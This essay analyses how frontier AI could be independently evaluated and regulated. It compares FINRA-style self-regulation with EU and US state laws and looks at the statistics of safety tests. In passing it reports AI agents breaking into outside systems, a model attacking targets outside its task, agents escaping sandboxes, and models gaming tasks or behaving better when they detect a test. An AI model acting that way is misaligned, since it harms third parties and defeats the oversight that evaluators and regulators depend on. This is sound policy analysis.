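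GAO reviews the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. In InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, a former FINRA official called the supervision "a little loose" after the 2021 review, though she saw no gap in the examinations of brokers. The SEC then set itself performance targets. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether supervision has improved FINRA, because the SEC considers its inspectors' findings sensitive and GAO left them out of the public report. An AI body would have much stronger reasons for secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues observe that tests of frontier models would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

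Critics say that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this complaint repeatedly, Kahn reports. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to comply. If Bennett is right, these fines fail for the same reason that too small a fine fails in the two-developer game.

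### The label that nobody received

The easiest complaint against FINRA to examine concerns its Rule 4111, which lets it declare a brokerage "restricted" if the firm and its brokers have much worse records than firms of similar size. A restricted firm may have to put money into a locked account, from which it can pay customers who win claims against it. Since June 2023, FINRA has been able to show the label on BrokerCheck, its public database.

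FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had that power. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which searched public records and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*), so it is not neutral either.

FINRA's defence is stronger than it looks from the numbers alone. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that meeting the numerical criteria is only the first stage. FINRA staff then evaluate the firm, consult it and make a decision, which the firm can challenge at a hearing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* (2021) compares the process to a funnel and says the aim is to get firms to improve so that they never receive the label.

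A firm that meets the criteria for the first time also gets one chance to escape by dismissing staff. In FINRA's example, four of a firm's ten brokers each have one finding of misconduct, so its score on that measure is 0.4. The threshold for a firm of its size is 0.2. If the firm dismisses three of the four within 30 business days, its score falls to 0.1 and it no longer meets the criteria.

Rozen reports that firms began responding to the rule in 2022, before the label was public, by changing their hiring and dismissing brokers with bad records. FINRA had calculated that 45 firms would have met the first-stage criteria in 2019. If the true number was about 13 a few years later, the threat worked on most of them, though SLCG may have counted differently. The dismissals may also have moved the problem to other firms, since a dismissed broker can look for another job.

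The absence of labels could mean that the rule deterred misconduct or that FINRA was reluctant to use it. When Rozen asked whether FINRA had declared any firm restricted, a spokesperson declined to say. FINRA could have settled much of the dispute by publishing how many firms met the criteria and why it chose not to restrict each one, with names removed if necessary. An AI standards body should publish the same information about models that cross a danger threshold and still reach the market.

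### What the better cases have in common

| Case | Who chooses the inspector | What can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Action by the state regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | Action by the state regulator |
| Responsible Care at first | Nobody | Nothing under the programme |
| INPO | INPO | Peer pressure, higher premiums and possible action by the government regulator |
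| FINRA | FINRA | A fine or other penalty, with the SEC behind it |

Industry has funded some of the stronger schemes as well as the weakest, and both INPO and FINRA depend on its money. The source of the money seems to matter less than whether the company under inspection can choose its inspector or cut off the funding, and whether someone with legal power will act on a bad report. The old system in Gujarat had a regulator but failed because the regulator received false readings. INPO had accurate information about Peach Bottom but could not make the owner act on it. A scheme for AI therefore needs honest reports and someone who can make companies act on them, which is why Mowshowitz said that a FINRA needs an SEC.

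An AI body would depend more on each member's money than FINRA does. FINRA oversees more than 3,300 firms, so it can offend almost any of them without risking much of its income. If five developers split the cost of an AI body equally and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its income. Even so, FINRA may be gentler with large members. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* reports a law firm's analysis, which found that FINRA's formal disciplinary actions fell by about 23% in 2025 while those against small firms rose by 27%. FINRA disputes the analysis's account of the longer trend for small firms, and small firms may simply break more rules. But if large members do get gentler treatment, the problem could be worse in an AI body, because nearly all its members would be large.

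### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the Gujarat system. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report a developer that tried to interfere.

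The fund would remove the most direct pressure. But no law would compel developers to contribute, so a company that disliked the reports could stop paying. Random assignment works better with hundreds of auditors than with the handful of organisations that can test a frontier model today. A developer would meet the same evaluators every few launches, and evaluators who had to rotate would take their knowledge of its systems with them. Rotation probably becomes worthwhile only once there are more evaluators.

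*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes funding the evaluator through a legally required levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, spreading it over everyone who uses AI in the United States, including users of foreign models. The levy would also weaken any single developer's influence over the budget. The separation would be incomplete because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, but no company could cancel the levy in response to a bad report.

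In Thomas's design, every developer with a model above 10^26 operations would have to join. A government supervisor, built out of CAISI, would set that threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer meant to use them only internally, which fills the largest gap in Hassabis's plan. The people who check compliance would be separate from those who design the tests.

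Thomas pays most attention to the board, where independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three seats. FINRA's board is similar, with 12 public members and 10 from industry. A new member would need majority support from both groups, which would prevent the industry from filling the independent seats with friends and the independents from choosing people the industry would ignore. He thinks the body would enforce its rules partly because members want their rivals scrutinised. That may be true while they compete fiercely, but five companies that meet every month could also stop pressing for scrutiny of each other.

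To prevent this, Thomas would let the supervisor ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could also act against developers directly. The industry would then have a reason to write a decent rule before the supervisor wrote a stricter one.

Nguyen and colleagues do not think a well-chosen board is enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but would not let their money influence the definition of "safe" or "tested". They would have organisations with a record of public service carry out the evaluations, and they suggest pairing the national security researchers at RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

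Thomas's levy looks like the better way to pay for testing, which needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Nguyen and colleagues have the better answer on who should write the standards. Writing them is much cheaper, so charities or a modest public grant might cover it. A small concession to industry would also do the most damage in the standards, because every later evaluation would repeat it.

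### Access, publication and outside researchers

Independent funding is of little use to an evaluator who cannot access the models. Nguyen and colleagues propose a multi-year agreement that covers both funding and access, including access to systems that a company uses only internally. A developer could not then quietly withdraw one while continuing the other. A legal duty to give access would be stronger, but SAFA could ask its members to sign a long contract as soon as it opens.

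Publication is harder because some results would help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting results into three categories: general ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities, which the government would keep secret. They want to settle these categories before the first alarming result, since officials tend to classify more when the boundaries are vague. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which allows redaction only on narrow grounds, could serve as a model for findings that are not secret.

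Some useful evaluators have no agreement with a developer. A university researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and could lose the account or receive a letter from its lawyers. Many companies invite outsiders to report security flaws in their software and reward those who do. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to set up similar programmes with a legal safe harbor, a promise of protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for passing the reports on to other developers, because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

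Nobody chooses or pays these researchers, so they avoid most of the conflict of interest. They can also find faults that a small official team would miss. But they see a model only once it is public, so they can do nothing about internal deployment. A company that offers a safe harbor voluntarily can withdraw it. Congress could make the protection permanent, though it would have to define the rules carefully so that criminals couldn't claim afterward that they were doing research.

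### Whether a government agency would be more independent

Thomas argues that the government could not replace an industry-funded body by doing the testing itself, because it could not hire the people. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would employ about ten and leave nothing for computers. Congress could allow a regulator to pay such salaries, charge the industry for them and skip the usual slow procedures. But Thomas says that Congress has never given a regulator all these powers, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations in fields such as finance and energy.

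The British AI Security Institute, which published the embarrassing result about GPT-6 Astra, is a partial counterexample. It still depends on developers for access, but its much larger budget suggests that the American staff shortage results at least partly from a funding decision that Congress could reverse.

Companies and politicians can capture an agency too. Thomas notes that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the private body's board, which the president could not dismiss, for independence. This is a serious argument after the government's treatment of Anthropic's models in June. But in his design the supervisor would approve the body's budget and could veto its board members, so a determined president would still have plenty of influence. Having two sets of overseers protects the public when they want different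 things, but Thomas's structure would not stop the White House and the largest developers if both wanted lenient tests.

Supervision also takes time. FINRA asked the SEC in June 2022 for permission to show the "restricted" label on BrokerCheck, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2023) came eight months later. That is too slow for tests that change every quarter, so the supervisor would have to approve only general rules and inspect the tests later to check whether the technical staff had made them too easy.

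Thomas accepts that only Congress can create the full version, but he thinks the president could start sooner. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial resources for national security, the government could sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the developers from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models that do not meet the resulting standards. Neither step would force Meta to join SAFA, though losing government customers might persuade it to.

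The founders of SAFA could write several of the other safeguards into its charter without anyone else's agreement. They could let the body assign the evaluators, guarantee the evaluators' right to publish, and pay several years' contributions in advance. A member could then still object to an unfavorable report, but not by withholding the contributions it had already paid.

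## Whether binding rules would do better in practice

Congress has not passed any of the federal bills, but the European Union and three American states already have laws on frontier AI, so we can compare voluntary schemes with existing laws. These laws are weaker than the word "binding" suggests, because none requires a model to pass a test before release and some of their most useful provisions do not take effect until 2028 or 2029.

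### What the laws require

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, and evaluation of the most advanced models by their developers | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Nothing unless a company signs it | Nobody directly, but signing helps to show compliance with the Act | 2025 |
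| California SB 53 | Disclosure, and following one's own safety framework | The state Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers, but the state must set criteria for recognising auditors | The Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | The same agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |
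| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, including a safety framework and incident reports | The state Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, and a yearly outside audit | The state Attorney General | Mostly 1 January 2028 |

The European law has the largest penalties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that makers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

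The Commission can evaluate a model before its release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the Act recommends an outside evaluator without requiring one.

Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, which is an important difference from SAFA, because SAFA cannot bind a company that stays out.

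The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. A rule like this could have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card if a court counted an "experimental" release as deployment.

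Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Hassabis's plan has no equivalent. How much the state learns will depend on what companies put in the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little guidance on this. It suggests that a developer describe what its internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

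The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only California's Attorney General can enforce these reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes. The penalty will matter mainly if a company commits many violations or fears the publicity of a court case.

California's two newer laws concern the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization", an expert auditor of AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an auditor may accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a completed audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Although SB 813 is a statute, it states that no developer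 has to hire an auditor, and a California State Senate press release accurately called it a "voluntary flexible framework".

AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company they are auditing, and members of the public can report misconduct to the state.

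Illinois was the first state to require audits of AI developers. Under SB 315, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. The auditor does not have to test the model. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the public gets a redacted summary.

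New York's law is closer to California's. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that all three states require transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports, and that their laws apply to any developer whose frontier models people in the state can use. That covers nearly every major developer in the world. As of October 2026, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws could lose force if Congress overrode state law.

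### The first year of SB 53

About a month after SB 53 took effect, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too early to judge whether the law worked. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener left the audits out of SB 53. He predicted that they could return under the next governor.

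The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report on SB 53 in November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as an answer to a dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

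The report notes that the danger became less hypothetical during that year, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

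They also treat several basic questions as undecided in California, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. A duty for developers to follow their frameworks would be hard to enforce before the state decides how specific those frameworks must be. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so both now have a stake in how the law turns out.

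Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, but it is much harder to know whether the company follows it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find out and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law only makes companies disclose what they intend to do. The Carnegie writers are more hopeful because they expect government bodies to verify the companies' claims. That depends on how California implements the law and whether it can find people qualified to check them.

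The incident reports may also miss a lot. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), losing control of a model counts if it causes "death or bodily injury", and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". No physical injury was reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that it had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived it in that way. Illinois will give companies only 72 hours, but a shorter deadline does not help if the incident falls outside the definition.

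The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly summaries of these incidents in 2027, giving outsiders their first official information about them. The summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how often incidents happen but not which companies are careless.

### How the European Union has used its powers

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed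 that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to such a request risks a fine. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that a recall is the most severe measure in the Act and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

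Two months later the Commission was still collecting facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a frontier developer, ordered it to fix a model or taken a model off the market.

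Four months is a short time for a regulator, and recalling a model before finding out what it had done would have been rash. Some people still wanted the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Joana Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. In November several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

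The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate, because the president of the United States can usually threaten a regulator with more than a company can. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

### Laws and pledges compared

So far, the public has learned more about frontier models from voluntary arrangements than from the new laws. The UK AI Security Institute published its result about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks because OpenAI had given it the model. METR's staff started work inside Anthropic five weeks after Amodei promised to let evaluators in. By contrast, Illinois will not require its first audits until almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, which is a year after the Joint Commitment's deadline for hiring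 an auditor.

Legislators can also change their minds, just as companies can, and delay the start of a law. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, though those rules are separate from the duties on frontier models.

The laws work better than voluntary commitments with companies that don't want to cooperate. Meta cannot escape the AI Act by refusing to sign the code, and a developer that doesn't want outside scrutiny will still need an auditor in Illinois from 2028. Anthropic, by contrast, could end its voluntary arrangement with METR, subject to any contract between them. This advantage of the laws is hard to see this year because the most willing companies have been doing the most.

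Laws may also influence companies before taking effect. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, released a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. The framework is voluntary and appeared well over a year before the main Illinois duties begin. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have written this framework without the legislation, so legislators probably deserve some credit for recent voluntary action.

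### Whether today's tests can support a legal pass

None of these laws requires a model to pass its tests, and the state of the tests is a good reason not to require it. After the White House signing, several evaluators told NPR that their results often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative "outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test a system with tools instead of a single model, and more still when they test several agents working together.

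The last of these cases matters a lot because companies can now set many agents to work on one task. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident passed messages to one another, which no test of a single agent would have revealed.

Evaluators also run out of hard enough tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, regulators would therefore have no dependable way to tell which models it covered.

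Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better during the test than they would afterwards.

Conrad Stosz of the non-profit Transluce, who also worked on the Carnegie report, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. These findings help someone decide how worried to be, but a legal pass has to be more reliable, because a regulator would be telling the public that a particular model may go on sale.

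### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a law forbids AI agents to break into other people's computers, and testers run an agent 300 times and see no break-ins. If the agent broke in on 1% of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no break-ins would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks in on no more than about 1% of runs. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would still lead to about 10,000 break-ins.

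The law could demand more runs. As an approximation, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n*, so ruling out one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. That many runs might be possible for a short question that a computer can mark, but not for a task that takes an agent two days.

A test with 300 runs also sorts models rather badly.

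| True failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

A model that would fail 5,000 times in a million uses has better than a one in five chance of passing. If its developer is allowed to retake the test without fixing anything, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 72%. A duty to pass would therefore need a rule about retakes, and someone would have to make sure that the developer had not practised on the same test in private.

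Even these numbers hold only if the runs are independent and real use resembles the test. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario end the same way, the testers have only 30 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Millions of customers will also think of situations that the testers did not.

Frequent faults are much easier to prove. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29% of the British institute's simulated runs. A model that fails this often has only about a 3% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. A regulator could therefore confidently fail such a model after far fewer runs than it would need to pass a better one.

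A bad result still needs interpretation. The institute tested Astra without its cyber filters, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that customers would never get that version. The law would have to state which version must pass, the one with filters or the one without. The answer might depend on how easily people can remove the filters and on whether the company's own staff use the model without them.

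### Duties that do not need mature tests

Supporters of binding rules reply that a legislature does not need a very good test to impose most of the duties they want. It can require developers to give evaluators access, report incidents, follow their stated policies and accept audits while the science of testing improves.

The case for binding rules is clearest on how much time evaluators get with a model. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its public release, cut down its plans to fit, and then got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining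 power and called for legal mandates. A law could set a minimum of 20 business days now. It would delay some launches by a few weeks but immediately improve the tests, because evaluators would have time to finish them.

Incident reports do not depend on prediction. If an agent has broken into another company's servers, its developer can report that without knowing how to measure the model's general tendency to break in. Brookings, a Washington think tank, values California's SB 53 partly because incident reports and quarterly summaries give officials continuing information instead of a single check. The definition of an incident should be wider than California's and include break-ins and escapes that injure nobody, because these near misses can warn officials before anyone is hurt. Developers will complain about reporting trivial events, and a sensible law would exempt cases where an agent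 merely tried to open a blocked website.

A duty to follow one's own policy is also enforceable today, but it makes specific promises legally riskier than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, which is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' existing frameworks are already vague. The duty therefore works best when the law also requires frameworks to include specifics, such as a named danger threshold, chosen by the company, and the action that follows when a model crosses it.

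Audits need somewhat more preparation. An auditor can do most of the work without settling how dangerous the model is. But NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and many of the people with the right skills have ties to the developers. Illinois will also require audits a year before California has to open its registry of auditors. These are reasons to start with the largest developers, as Illinois does, and perhaps to train auditors before 2028, but they are weak reasons to keep audits voluntary.

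A company could fulfil all four duties and still release a disastrous model. It could give the evaluators a month, publish their worrying report, follow its own weak policy exactly and pass an audit confirming that it did. A law should therefore probably also let a public authority restrict a model when there is strong evidence of serious danger. The European Commission already has such a power. An authority needs good evidence that the particular model is dangerous, which the courts can review, but it does not need a test that proves models safe. Without such a law, a sufficiently alarmed government may improvise, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

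A general requirement that models pass an evaluation before release has to wait. Evaluators have no agreed thresholds, and they cannot show that a rare failure is rare enough or that a model that behaves well in a test will continue to do so outside it. If a legislature imposed the requirement now, officials would have to choose between a low standard that almost every model meets and a high one that no developer can prove it has met. Official certificates that a model is "safe" also have to wait, as do automatic limits based on time horizons longer than the tasks can measure.

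Laws could require models to pass some narrow tests sooner. For example, a law could require a model's filters to block a list of known attacks, because a second team can repeat each attack and clearly see whether the filters block it. Developers would learn to block the listed attacks and might neglect others, so evaluators would have to keep adding new ones.

For the broader tests, legislators need a record of how accurate earlier predictions were. If evaluators predict that an agent will almost never leave its sandbox and incident reports later show that it did so every month, nobody should make that test a condition of release. Few people outside the companies can now make this comparison, because evaluations are often confidential and incidents often go unreported.
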